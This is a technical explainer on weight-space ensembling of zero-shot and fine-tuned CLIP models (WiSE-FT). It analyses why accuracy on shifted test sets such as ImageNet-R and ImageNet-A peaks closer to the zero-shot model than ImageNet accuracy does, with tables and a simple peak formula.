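# Why shifted-data accuracy peaks closer to the zero-shot model than in-distribution accuracy

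## The two models, the path between them and the two accuracies

Engineers usually build an image classifier in two stages. They pretrain a neural network on a very large and varied body of data, then fine-tune it by continuing to train it on a smaller labelled dataset for one task. Some pretrained networks can already do the task without any training on that dataset. Such a network is called the zero-shot model before fine-tuning and the fine-tuned model afterwards. Since the two models share an architecture, one can average their corresponding weights to obtain a third network.

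That third network is often more accurate than either of the two it came from. The best average gives more weight to the fine-tuned model when the test images are like those in the fine-tuning dataset, but it usually lies closer to the zero-shot model when the images were collected in some other way. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues turned the averaging into a method called WiSE-FT and measured its effects in detail in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2022.

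### Classifying images from class names

Most of the measurements concern CLIP, a family of models from OpenAI. A CLIP model has an image encoder g, which turns an image x into a list of d numbers, and a text encoder h, which turns a piece of text s into another list of d numbers. The training data are images from the web and the text that accompanied them. OpenAI's *CLIP* describes the training task as predicting which of 32,768 randomly sampled text snippets belongs to a given image. Training adjusts both encoders so that the inner product ⟨g(x), h(s)⟩ is larger for true pairs than for mismatched ones.

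This is enough to classify images. To separate dogs from cats, one encodes the captions "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", encodes the image, and picks the caption with the larger inner product. With k classes there are k captions, and their encodings, placed side by side as columns, form a matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. The class scores are then

f(x) = g(x)ᵀW₀,

and the highest score is the model's answer. (In practice Wortsman and colleagues combined 80 caption templates for each class.) Once W₀ exists, the text encoder has no further work to do. What remains is an image encoder with a linear classifier on top, which is the form of an ordinary image classifier, and this is why one can fine-tune it like any other. By OpenAI's account, zero-shot CLIP equals the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of the 1.28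 million labelled examples on which ResNet-50 trained.

### ImageNet and five shifted test sets

ImageNet, in the version that matters here, is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When it serves as the fine-tuning dataset, accuracy on its held-out images is the in-distribution accuracy. The term fits the zero-shot model loosely, since that model has not trained on ImageNet, and Wortsman and colleagues avoided it for this reason. It always refers below to the distribution used for fine-tuning. Shifted-data accuracy is accuracy on test images with the same labels that someone collected or drew differently. Five such test sets recur throughout the literature:

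- ImageNetV2 repeats the original collection as closely as possible. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, took 10,000 new photographs from the same source, the photo site Flickr, restricted themselves to a similar period, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions.
- ImageNet-R replaces photographs with renditions. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, gathered 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries and the like, from 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's own annotators had instructions to leave such pictures out.
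- ImageNet Sketch consists of more than 50,000 hand-drawn sketches and covers every ImageNet class. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) treats it as a narrower case of the shift in ImageNet-R.
- ObjectNet contains crowd-sourced pictures of objects with controls on background, rotation and viewpoint, as *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes. Of its classes, 113 overlap with ImageNet's.
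- ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 classes, all of which ResNet-50 networks misclassified. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded 81,413 dragonfly photographs, for example, discarded those that their ResNet-50s could handle, and chose 80 of the remainder by hand.

Some of these sets differ from ImageNet much more than others. On ImageNetV2, the classifiers that Recht and colleagues tested lost 11 to 14 percentage points, which they attribute to slightly harder images. On ImageNet-R, a ResNet-50 misclassifies 63.9% of images, compared with 7.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. On ImageNet-A, DenseNet-121, also trained on ImageNet, gets about 2% right, a drop of about 90 points, although the dataset's makers estimate human accuracy at roughly 90%.

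These figures show how much accuracy networks trained on ImageNet lose, so they do not measure absolute distances between the datasets. ImageNet-A consists of images chosen because one such network misclassified them. The ranking can be quite different for a zero-shot model. The mid-sized CLIP model ViT-B/16 scores 77.6% on ImageNet-R and only 68.3% on ImageNet, though ImageNet-R has a fifth as many classes, which makes a high score easier. An average over the five sets also counts drawings twice, because both ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch contain them.

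### What fine-tuning changes

V denotes the weights of the image encoder, W the classifier matrix, and θ = [V, W] the two together. Fine-tuning adjusts weights to lower the cross-entropy loss on the training images, which grows as the model gives less probability to the correct class. Two common methods are linear-classifier fine-tuning, which changes only W and keeps V at its pretrained values, and end-to-end fine-tuning, which changes both. In their end-to-end runs, Wortsman and colleagues started the classifier at W₀, so training began from the zero-shot model, and they normally trained for ten passes through the data.

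For ViT-B/16, end-to-end fine-tuning on ImageNet raised ImageNet accuracy from 68.3% to 81.3% and lowered average accuracy on the five shifted sets from 58.1% to 53.8%. Fine-tuning only the linear classifier had smaller effects, raising ImageNet accuracy to 79.9% and lowering the shifted average to 57.2%. End-to-end fine-tuning raised accuracy by 9 points on ImageNetV2, a near-copy of ImageNet, but lowered it by 12 points on ImageNet-R and 13 on ImageNet-A.

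Fine-tuning does not always lower accuracy under shift. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a different network, pretrained on the labelled image collection JFT-300M, its average accuracy on the shifted sets rose from 65.3% to 69.8%. The effect also depends heavily on the training settings. Two runs of ten passes whose learning rates differed by a factor of ten ended within 0.3 points of each other on ImageNet but as much as 8 points apart under shift. A fine-tuned model's ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy it has lost on the shifted sets.

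Fine-tuning improves accuracy on its own distribution because training minimizes the loss there. The decline elsewhere is harder to explain. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) worked out one mechanism in a simple linear model, f(x) = vᵀBx, where B extracts features from the input and v is the final layer. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs. The gradient of the training loss with respect to B has X as its last factor. For any direction u that is orthogonal to all the training inputs, Xu = 0, so training leaves Bu unchanged. As training changes the features of familiar inputs, the final layer adapts to them and then performs badly on unfamiliar inputs, whose features have not changed.

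Kumar and colleagues compared the two ways of fine-tuning on ten shifts. Training the whole network gave 85% accuracy in-distribution and 59% on shifted data, while training only the last layer gave 83% and 66%. Much of the whole-network method's loss on shifted data came from starting with a random final layer. Training that layer first and then the whole network gave shifted-data accuracy 10 points higher than ordinary end-to-end training.

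This mechanism can be only part of the explanation for CLIP. The end-to-end runs of Wortsman and colleagues began with a good final layer, the zero-shot classifier, and shifted-data accuracy still fell. Linear-classifier fine-tuning provides stronger evidence, because it leaves the encoder untouched and so cannot distort its features, yet it lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet-R from 77.6% to 70.8%. OpenAI conjectured more generally that training on a benchmark resembles studying only past exam papers. In its own test, fitting a linear classifier to CLIP's features added almost 10 points on ImageNet and nothing, on average, across seven other datasets. The comparison is suggestive, but it does not settle whether such a model has memorised particular examples or learned patterns that hold only for that benchmark.

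### Mixing the weights

Let θ0 be the weights of the zero-shot model and θ1 those of the fine-tuned model. The straight path between them is

θ(α) = (1 − α)·θ0 + α·θ1,

where the mixing coefficient α runs from 0 to 1 and gives the fine-tuned model's share. At α = 0.25, for instance, every weight in the network sits a quarter of the way from its zero-shot value to its fine-tuned value. WiSE-FT, short for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning, amounts to two steps: fine-tune in the usual way, then replace the result with θ(α) for some chosen α. The final network is the same size as before and costs no more to run. Trying another α requires no new training either, only another evaluation, and Wortsman and colleagues could therefore test 21 values at intervals of 0.05.

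The recommended setting for users with no particular knowledge of their problem is α = 0.5. For ViT-B/16 fine-tuned end-to-end, it gave 81.7% on ImageNet and 63.0% on the shifted average, both higher than at either end of the path. Lower learning rates, fewer passes through the data, and a penalty on moving away from θ0 also trade one accuracy against the other, but none matched the combinations of accuracies available along the path. Of the alternatives, only other ways of averaging weights did, such as a running average kept during training.

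The mixed network θ(α) is a weight-space ensemble. The older and more familiar kind is an output-space ensemble, which runs both networks on the image and averages their class scores:

(1 − α)·f(x, θ0) + α·f(x, θ1).

This takes twice the computation, but it works for any two classifiers with the same list of classes, including networks of different architectures, whose weights can't be averaged.

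When fine-tuning has changed only the linear classifier, the distinction disappears. Both models then share the same features g(x), and

(1 − α)·g(x)ᵀW₀ + α·g(x)ᵀW₁ = g(x)ᵀ[(1 − α)·W₀ + α·W₁],

where W₁ is the classifier after fine-tuning. Averaging the scores and averaging the weights are the same operation. This makes linear-classifier fine-tuning the easier case to analyse, since each score changes along a straight line as α grows.

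With end-to-end fine-tuning, the two ensembles generally differ because a network's output is not a linear function of all its weights. They coincide if the output changes linearly along the path, because f(x, θ(α)) then equals f(x, θ0) plus a fraction α of the total change f(x, θ1) − f(x, θ0), which rearranges into the output-space formula. Wortsman and colleagues proved this and suggested that fine-tuning may come close to meeting this condition, since earlier work had found that linear approximations improve late in training. In practice, they observed a difference between the two ensembles, though both gave favourable results.

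Averaging all the weights works, which is somewhat surprising. When two networks are trained separately from random starting points, their average is normally no more accurate than an untrained network. Reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, leaves its outputs unchanged, so two networks may do the same job with their units in different orders, and averaging then blends unrelated weights. A fine-tuned model, however, started out as the zero-shot model, and accuracy stays high all the way between them.

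### One path, two best values of α

The peak coefficient of a test distribution is the α at which accuracy on it is highest. For ViT-B/16 fine-tuned end-to-end on ImageNet, the peak for ImageNet is near α = 0.7, and the peak for the average of the five shifted sets is at α = 0.4. Between these values, adding more of the fine-tuned model improves accuracy on ImageNet but reduces average accuracy on the shifted sets, although the same networks are tested on both. If every network on the path lost the same amount of accuracy on the shifted images, the two peaks would coincide, so something about those images must make the benefit of moving towards the fine-tuned model end sooner.

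## Where the peaks fall

Average accuracy over the five shifted test sets peaks at α = 0.4, but the individual sets peak at quite different values of α. Wortsman and colleagues published the accuracy on each set at all 21 values of α. The table below gives their results for CLIP ViT-B/16 after end-to-end fine-tuning on ImageNet. Accuracies are percentages. Where the table shows a range of coefficients, the values of α tested within it tied for the highest accuracy, to the nearest tenth of a point.

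| Test set | Zero-shot | Highest on the path | Fine-tuned | Peak coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3 | 82.6 | 81.3 | 0.65–0.75 |
| ImageNetV2 | 61.9 | 73.2 | 70.9 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 48.2 | 54.1 | 46.3 | 0.40 |
| ObjectNet | 53.0 | 57.7 | 49.6 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet-A | 49.8 | 54.6 | 36.7 | 0.25–0.30 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.6 | 80.1 | 65.6 | 0.20–0.30 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 58.1 | 63.5 | 53.8 | 0.40 |

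Accuracy on ImageNetV2 peaks in the same place as accuracy on ImageNet, although its best value is more than nine points lower. So neither lower accuracy nor a new collection of photographs is enough by itself to move the peak towards the zero-shot model. The peak is closer to the zero-shot model on datasets whose images differ from ImageNet's in style or viewpoint, or were selected for being difficult.

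The peak of the average also depends on which test sets are included. Without ImageNetV2, the average over the other four sets peaks at 0.30 to 0.35 instead of 0.40.

All of these peaks lie between the two ends of the path. ImageNet-A is the most striking case. Fine-tuning lowers accuracy on it by 13 points, yet the network a quarter of the way along the path is 4.8 points more accurate than the zero-shot model.

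### The same order in six pretrained models

Wortsman and colleagues ran the same sweep on five other pretrained models. ViT-L/14@336 is a larger CLIP model. ALIGN resembles CLIP but was trained on a different set of images and captions. BASIC-M and the larger BASIC-L were also trained on images and text. ViT-H/14 is the network pretrained on JFT-300M, which has about 18,000 classes. To make it a zero-shot classifier, the researchers matched 973 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to JFT classes by hand.

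The training also differed. For the BASIC models, the researchers fine-tuned the image and text encoders together on half of ImageNet's training images, still training them to match images to captions. For four of the six models, they also fine-tuned a linear classifier alone.

The last two columns of the next table show the accuracy lost by using the wrong peak. One shows how many points the shifted average falls below its best when α is set to ImageNet's peak coefficient. The other shows how many points ImageNet accuracy falls below its best when α is set to the shifted average's peak coefficient. Where a peak covers a range of α, the loss is also given as a range.

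| Model and training | ImageNet peak | Shifted-average peak | Shifted points lost at ImageNet's peak | ImageNet points lost at the shifted peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, end-to-end | 0.65–0.75 | 0.40 | 2.1–3.7 | 2.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336, end-to-end | 0.60–0.70 | 0.35 | 1.4–2.5 | 1.4 |
| ALIGN, end-to-end | 0.90–0.95 | 0.45–0.55 | 2.2–2.8 | 1.6–2.5 |
| JFT ViT-H/14, end-to-end | 0.90–1.00 | 0.60–0.70 | 1.3–2.7 | 0.7–1.5 |
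| BASIC-M, both encoders | 0.75–1.00 | 0.45 | 1.3–4.2 | 0.8 |
| BASIC-L, both encoders | 0.50–0.80 | 0.10–0.20 | 1.6–4.6 | 0.4–1.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, linear classifier | 0.90 | 0.35 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336, linear classifier | 0.80–0.95 | 0.50 | 1.1–2.6 | 1.6 |
| ALIGN, linear classifier | 0.80–0.95 | 0.35–0.45 | 1.3–2.7 | 1.8–2.8 |
| JFT ViT-H/14, linear classifier | 0.95–1.00 | 0.50–0.60 | 1.7–2.3 | 1.6–2.5 |

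(For BASIC-L, a few values inside the ImageNet range fall 0.1 points short of the top.)

In all ten runs, the shifted average peaks closer to the zero-shot model, and the two ranges never overlap. The smallest distance between them is 0.20, for the JFT network fine-tuned end-to-end, and the largest is 0.55, for the linear classifier on ViT-B/16. The runs are not independent, because one team ran them all with the same test sets and several share a pretrained model. Still, the pretrained models differ in data and training objectives, and the order of the peaks is the same for every one.

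The positions of the peaks vary far more than their order does. The shifted average peaks at 0.10 to 0.20 for BASIC-L and at 0.60 to 0.70 for the JFT network fine-tuned end-to-end, which is about where CLIP peaks on ImageNet, so shifted data does not always favor a small α. The peak for a single test set also depends on the model. On ImageNet-A, it is at 0.10 for BASIC-L, 0.25 to 0.30 for ViT-B/16, 0.50 to 0.55 for ALIGN and 0.60 for the JFT network. The ranking of the shifted sets changes too. ALIGN peaks earliest on ObjectNet, at 0.20 to 0.35, whereas ViT-B/16 peaks later on ObjectNet than on ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R. Any explanation therefore has to involve the zero-shot and fine-tuned networks as well as the images.

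In the linear-classifier runs, mixing adds at most 0.1 points to the fine-tuned model's ImageNet accuracy, so the ImageNet peak is close to the fine-tuned end. The shifted average still peaks at 0.35 to 0.60. These runs leave the encoder's features unchanged, so changing how the classifier weights those features is enough to separate the peaks widely.

### The stretch between the peaks

Choosing α means trading one accuracy for the other on only part of the path. For ViT-B/16 fine-tuned end-to-end, moving from α = 0 to 0.40 raises both, ImageNet accuracy by 12.2 points and the shifted average by 5.4. The trade-off exists only between about 0.40 and 0.65, where ImageNet accuracy gains another 2.1 points and the shifted average loses 2.1. Beyond 0.75, both accuracies fall all the way to the fine-tuned model.

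The same holds for any two curves that each rise to a single peak and then fall. Between the peaks, one curve rises while the other falls, and outside that range they rise or fall together. The published curves have this shape, apart from wobbles of about 0.1 points near some of the peaks. So if only these two accuracies matter, a value of α outside the range is never the best choice, however the two are weighted.

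Between the two peaks, raising α gains less ImageNet accuracy and loses more shifted accuracy as α grows. For ViT-B/16, going from 0.40 to 0.45 raises ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points and lowers the shifted average by 0.2 points. Going from 0.60 to 0.65 raises ImageNet accuracy by only 0.2 points and lowers the shifted average by 0.5. The mean of the two accuracies is highest, at 72.3%, when α is 0.50 or 0.55.

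The drop in accuracy also varies widely across the five shifted sets. At α = 0.70, in the middle of ImageNet's peak, the shifted average is 2.9 points below its best. Accuracy is 7.2 points below its best on ImageNet-A, 4.9 on ImageNet-R, 2.7 on ObjectNet and 1.7 on ImageNet Sketch, with no loss on ImageNetV2. On ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, the mixed network is about 2.4 points less accurate than the zero-shot model. Someone who tuned α on ImageNet alone would thus have made the model worse on these two sets, and could not have seen this in the ImageNet results.

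Even so, choosing the wrong peak loses much less accuracy than not mixing at all. Without mixing, the fine-tuned ViT-B/16's average accuracy on shifted data is 9.7 points below that of the best mixture.

### How precisely one can locate a peak

The curves are flat near their peaks. For ViT-B/16 fine-tuned end-to-end, every α from 0.55 to 0.90 gives an ImageNet accuracy within half a point of the best, and every α from 0.25 to 0.50 does the same for the shifted average, so the two ranges do not overlap. For the larger ViT-L/14@336, the ranges are 0.45 to 0.90 and 0.25 to 0.50, so α = 0.45 or 0.50 is within half a point of the best on both. BASIC-L barely has an ImageNet peak, since every α from 0.20 to 1.00 is within half a point of the best.

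Other fine-tuning datasets give similar results in-distribution. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model on each of seven datasets, including ImageNet, Stanford Cars and Describable Textures. On all seven, the network at α = 0.5 was more accurate on held-out data than the fine-tuned model and at most 0.6 points below the best network on the path.

Flat tops matter because test sets are finite. If a network has true accuracy p and one measures it on n randomly drawn images, the standard error of the measurement is

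√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error is 0.44 percentage points for ImageNetV2, which has 10,000 images and an accuracy of about 73%. For ImageNet-A, which has 7,500 images, it is 0.57 points near the peak. Differences of 0.1 points between neighbouring values of α look far too small to detect with errors of this size.

The comparison is more precise than that, however, because all the networks classify the same images. Suppose that going from one α to the next turns b images from wrong to right and c images from right to wrong. The accuracy changes by (b − c)/n, with a standard error of roughly √(b + c)/n when b and c are similar. Images that both networks get right, or both get wrong, add no noise. If 100 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 images switched between right and wrong, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.1 percentage points.

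Wortsman and colleagues published accuracies but not these counts, so the exact errors for their sweeps can't be calculated. But the example gives an idea of their size. ViT-B/16 scores 73.2% on ImageNetV2 at α = 0.70 and 73.1% at 0.65 and 0.75. That lead is about ten images, and the true peak could easily be at one of the neighbouring values. Most of the peak coefficients in the tables can reasonably be read as accurate to within 0.05 or 0.10, and as less accurate where the top of the curve is very flat. The accuracies at the peaks are also slightly optimistic, because picking the highest of 21 noisy measurements tends to select one that is high by chance.

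The distance between the peaks is much more certain. On ImageNet-A, ViT-B/16 loses 7.2 points between α = 0.30 and 0.70, or about 540 images. Even if one treats the two accuracies as coming from separate samples, which overstates the error, the loss is about nine standard errors. On ImageNet, which has 50,000 held-out images, the 2.1-point difference between 0.40 and 0.70 is also far larger than sampling error could explain. These calculations leave out variation between fine-tuning runs. The published sweeps give one fine-tuned network per combination of model and training method, and another run with a different learning rate might well have its peaks elsewhere.

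ImageNetV2's peak does not always match ImageNet's as closely as it does for ViT-B/16. For ViT-L/14@336, ImageNetV2 peaks at 0.50 and ImageNet at 0.60 to 0.70. But accuracy on ImageNetV2 between 0.60 and 0.70 is only 0.2 to 0.4 points lower than at 0.50, which is 20 to 40 images, so this may be chance. The difference is larger for BASIC-L, where ImageNetV2 peaks at 0.20 to 0.30 and ImageNet at 0.50 to 0.80. Across that higher range, accuracy on ImageNetV2 is 0.5 to 1.1 points below its best. BASIC-L is also the only model in the table for which fine-tuning lowered accuracy on ImageNetV2, from 80.5% to 79.8%. Across all ten runs, ImageNetV2 never peaks at a clearly higher α than ImageNet. Accuracy on a close copy of the fine-tuning distribution usually peaks near the same α as on the original, but it can peak closer to the zero-shot model, as it does on shifted data, when the zero-shot model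 is already very good.

### Averaging outputs instead of weights

In *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*, Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024) report that ViT-B/16 reaches its best ImageNet accuracy at α = 0.5 and its best average accuracy on the five shifted sets at α = 0.3. The discrepancy with 0.65–0.75 and 0.40 is surprising at first, because for this experiment they downloaded the fine-tuned network that Wortsman and colleagues had released.

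The likely reason is that the curve in question comes from an output-space ensemble. The figure's caption speaks only of "the ensemble model", but one can identify it from the accuracies. According to the text, using the best α for shifted data costs 3.6 points on ImageNet, and using the best α for ImageNet costs 1.6 points on shifted data. In the output-space sweep that Zhu and colleagues tabulate, α = 0.3 gives 78.6% on ImageNet and 61.8% on the shifted average. Their output-space ensemble tuned for ImageNet has 82.2% and 60.2%. The differences are exactly 3.6 and 1.6. On the weight-space path, by contrast, the shifted average reaches 63.5%. (The caption attaches the 3.6 points to shifted data and the 1.6 points to ImageNet. The tables support the text.)

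The peaks at 0.5 and 0.3 neither replicate nor contradict the weight-space peaks, because Zhu and colleagues averaged the two networks' class probabilities, and a given α need not have the same effect on probabilities as on weights. But the peaks come in the same order when the same two networks are mixed either way, so the early peak on shifted data can't be just a peculiarity of averaging weights.

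Zhu and colleagues found the same order on two smaller datasets. They fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and used nine matching classes of STL-10 as shifted data. The ensemble was best on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.7 and best on STL-10 at α = 0.3. At α = 0.7, STL-10 accuracy was 2.0 points below its peak, and at α = 0.3, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 2.7 points below its peak. These coefficients, too, most likely describe averaged outputs. The weight-space ensemble tuned for CIFAR-10 scores 97.8% on STL-10, so a 2.0-point gap would put its peak at an almost perfect 99.8%. The output-space ensemble scores 96.6%, which would put its peak at 98.6%.

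### When fine-tuning helps on shifted data too

The shifted-data peak can come before the ImageNet peak even when fine-tuning causes no net loss of accuracy on shifted data. The JFT network's shifted average rose with fine-tuning. Its shifted-data peak lies further along the path, at 0.60 to 0.70, but still well short of the ImageNet peak at 0.90 to 1.00. When ALIGN was fine-tuned end-to-end, its shifted average rose slightly, from 74.6% to 75.0%, and its peaks are at least 0.35 apart.

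BASIC-L is at the other extreme. Fine-tuning raised its ImageNet accuracy by only 1.9 points and lowered its shifted average by 7.8 points, and that average peaks at 0.10 to 0.20. The results for BASIC-L and the JFT network suggest that the peak for a test distribution moves closer to the fine-tuned model the more fine-tuning improves accuracy on that distribution.

The amount of training data has an effect in the same direction. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned linear classifiers with 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 examples per class and averaged the results over the seven datasets above. With one example per class, the fine-tuned classifier was less accurate than the zero-shot model, and values of α near the zero-shot end worked well. With more examples, larger values of α worked better. These results measure in-distribution accuracy, so accuracy can peak near the zero-shot end even without a distribution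 shift.

Larger benefits from fine-tuning appear in WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts that arise in practical use. Its FMoW dataset contains satellite images, and the shifted test images come from other years and are scored by the accuracy in the worst region. The iWildCam dataset contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, with new camera locations as the shift. Its score is macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and then gives every class equal weight. Zero-shot CLIP does badly on both datasets. Wortsman and colleagues report these results:

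| Test data | Zero-shot | α = 0.5 | Fine-tuned | Best on the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, in-distribution accuracy | 28.0 | 73.0 | 73.3 | 74.8 |
| FMoW, shifted, worst region | 23.8 | 49.5 | 46.0 | 49.7 |
| iWildCam, in-distribution macro F1 | 15.1 | 55.8 | 52.1 | 55.8 |
| iWildCam, shifted macro F1 | 15.5 | 46.1 | 39.9 | 46.4 |

The table doesn't list the values of α at which the best scores occurred, but it still constrains them. In-distribution accuracy on FMoW is lower at α = 0.5 than at α = 1, so if the curve has a single peak, that peak must be above 0.5. At α = 0.5, accuracy is within 0.2 points of the best on the shifted FMoW images but 1.8 points short of the best in-distribution. This fits the usual pattern, in which the shifted peak falls at a lower α, but doesn't prove it, since the shifted peak could also be somewhat above 0.5. For iWildCam, α = 0.5 is the best or very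 nearly the best on both distributions, so the table doesn't show which peak comes first.

Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) obtained a different result on iWildCam in *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 and evaluated the mixture only at α = 0.5. It scored 38.6 in-distribution and 31.1 on shifted data, compared with 46.5 and 36.4 for the fine-tuned model. Because the fine-tuned model scored higher on both, both peaks must lie above 0.5 if each curve has only one peak. Their zero-shot model scored 11.5 and 12.7, lower than the one Wortsman and colleagues used, which may explain why giving it half the weight reduced the scores so much. Either way, α = 0.5 is not a safe default when the zero-shot model performs very poorly on the task.

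The opposite happens on video frames. Wortsman and colleagues tested linear-classifier fine-tuning on YTBB-Robust, which measures robustness to the small changes between neighbouring frames. The zero-shot model scored 95.8%, the fine-tuned model 66.5% and the mixture at α = 0.5 89.7%. The best network on the path reached 96.0%, only 0.2 points above the zero-shot model, and its α must be below 0.5 if we again assume a single peak.

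### DomainNet and fashion search

DomainNet contains pictures of the same kinds of objects in several styles, including photographs, sketches, paintings and clip art. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on one style and tested it on three others. They first compared several fine-tuning methods trained on sketches, and none did better than the zero-shot model on the other styles. This result alone could suggest that accuracy on shifted data peaks at α = 0, meaning that any move away from the zero-shot model lowers it.

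Their own mixing results rule that out. For the model fine-tuned on sketches, accuracy on the other three styles was 72.8% at the zero-shot end and 62.4% at the fine-tuned end, but 75.2% at α = 0.5. For the model fine-tuned on photographs, the corresponding figures were 65.8%, 60.2% and 68.9%. So some mixture beats the zero-shot model in both cases, and the peak lies inside the path. (Nor does the finding about fine-tuning methods hold for all that they tested. In their full comparison, averaged over four training styles, four methods without this kind of mixing also beat the zero-shot model, including the one they propose.)

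However, testing a single value of α cannot locate both peaks. On sketches, the α = 0.5 mixture was 0.3 points less accurate than the fine-tuned model, so the in-distribution peak is above 0.5 if there is only one. The shifted-data peak could be on either side of 0.5.

Xue and Xu (2026), in *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2*, studied image retrieval rather than classification. Their model searches a catalogue for product photographs that match a text query. They fine-tuned it on one company's catalogue, mixed the result with the original model, and tested ten values of α from 0 to 1. They measured recall at 10, the share of relevant products that appear among the first ten results. Recall at 10 depends on how the model ranks thousands of images, not on whether it picks the right class, so its peaks may not behave like accuracy peaks.

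| Test data | Original model | α = 0.4 | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own catalogue, long queries | 0.679 | 0.795 | 0.768 |
| Fashion200k, a public catalogue | 0.261 | 0.286 | 0.248 |

On Fashion200k, the shifted data, recall peaks between α = 0.3 and 0.5. On the company's own catalogue, Xue and Xu describe a steep rise up to 0.4 followed by a plateau, although the fine-tuned model scores 0.027 lower than the mixture at 0.4. The in-distribution peak is therefore probably at or slightly above 0.4, so the two peaks may coincide.

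The training method could be part of the reason. Xue and Xu added a penalty for moving the image encodings away from the original model's, which restrains the changes that fine-tuning makes. Their sweep is good evidence that mixing the original and fine-tuned models can beat both in a search task, on familiar and unfamiliar catalogues. It does not establish that the shifted-data peak is closer to the original model than the in-distribution peak is.

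## What fixes the position of a peak

The position of a peak depends mainly on two numbers: how much fine-tuning changes the accuracy on a test set, and how much mixing adds in the middle of the path. Wortsman and colleagues made an observation about the ImageNet family of test sets that leads to both. If A(α) is the accuracy at mixing coefficient α, then

A(α) ≥ (1 − α)·A(0) + α·A(1)

for every α from 0 to 1. The right-hand side is the straight line between the two endpoint accuracies. Anyone can reach that line without mixing weights at all, by using the fine-tuned model on a random fraction α of the images and the zero-shot model on the rest. The height of the curve above the line is therefore what mixing adds to a random choice between the two models.

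This condition is weaker than concavity. A concave curve lies on or above the straight line between any two of its points, whereas the observation concerns only the line between the two ends. Suppose accuracy is 60% at both ends, 70% at α = 0.3 and α = 0.7, and 65% at α = 0.5. That curve stays above 60% between the ends, but it has two peaks with a dip between them, which a concave curve can't have. The observation also doesn't guarantee that some mixture beats both ends, since a curve can stay above the line and still rise all the way to α = 1.

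### A formula with two numbers

The endpoint gap Δ is A(1) − A(0), and the midpoint gain h is A(0.5) minus the average of the two endpoint accuracies. The simplest smooth curve that is zero at both ends and equal to h in the middle is 4hα(1 − α). Adding it to the straight line gives

A(α) ≈ A(0) + Δα + 4hα(1 − α).

The slope of this curve is Δ + 4h(1 − 2α), which is zero at

α* = 1/2 + Δ/(8h).

The peak is in the middle if the two models are equally accurate. A positive Δ moves it towards the fine-tuned model, and a negative Δ moves it towards the zero-shot model. A larger h keeps it closer to the middle. The peak lies inside the path only if Δ is between −4h and 4h. Outside that range, one of the two original models is the best on the path.

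The peaks in the third column of numbers below are new calculations, which apply this formula to the accuracies Wortsman and colleagues published for CLIP ViT-B/16, fine-tuned end-to-end. Wortsman and colleagues did not propose the formula. On ImageNet, for example, the accuracies at α = 0, 0.5 and 1 are 68.3%, 81.7% and 81.3%, so Δ = 13.0, h = 81.7 − 74.8 = 6.9, and α* = 0.5 + 13.0/55.2 = 0.74.

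| Test set | Δ | h | Calculated peak | Measured peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 13.0 | 6.9 | 0.74 | 0.65–0.75 |
| ImageNetV2 | 9.0 | 6.4 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet Sketch | −1.9 | 6.65 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| ObjectNet | −3.4 | 6.0 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet-A | −13.1 | 8.95 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.30 |
| ImageNet-R | −12.0 | 7.1 | 0.29 | 0.20–0.30 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | −4.3 | 7.05 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

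The largest error is 0.06, on ImageNet Sketch. Because h includes the accuracy of one mixture, this tests the curve's shape and is not a forecast from the two original models. Still, three of the 21 measured accuracies are enough to locate the peak.

The formula also works for the other models. Each of the ten training runs in the previous section has two peaks, one on ImageNet and one on the shifted average. Nineteen of the twenty calculated values fall inside the measured range or within about 0.05 of it. The exception is the shifted average for the linear classifier on ViT-B/16, where the formula gives 0.45 and the measured peak is at 0.35.

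Some of the differences in peak position between models come from differences in the midpoint gain, h. Fine-tuning raises ALIGN's ImageNet accuracy by 11.8 points, slightly less than ViT-B/16's 13.0, yet ALIGN's ImageNet peak is much closer to the fine-tuned model, at 0.90 to 0.95. This is because ALIGN's midpoint gain is only 4.0 points, compared with 6.9 for ViT-B/16, and a smaller midpoint gain shifts the peak less toward the middle.

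The midpoint gain h also determines how flat the curve is near its peak. Under the formula, missing the peak by a distance d lowers accuracy by 4hd² points. For ViT-B/16's shifted average, a miss of 0.3 should lower accuracy by 2.5 points, and the measured drop from α = 0.40 to α = 0.70 is 2.9 points. On ImageNet, BASIC-L has an h of only 1.35, so the same miss should lower accuracy by half a point, which is why its ImageNet curve hardly seems to have a peak.

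### Where the formula fails

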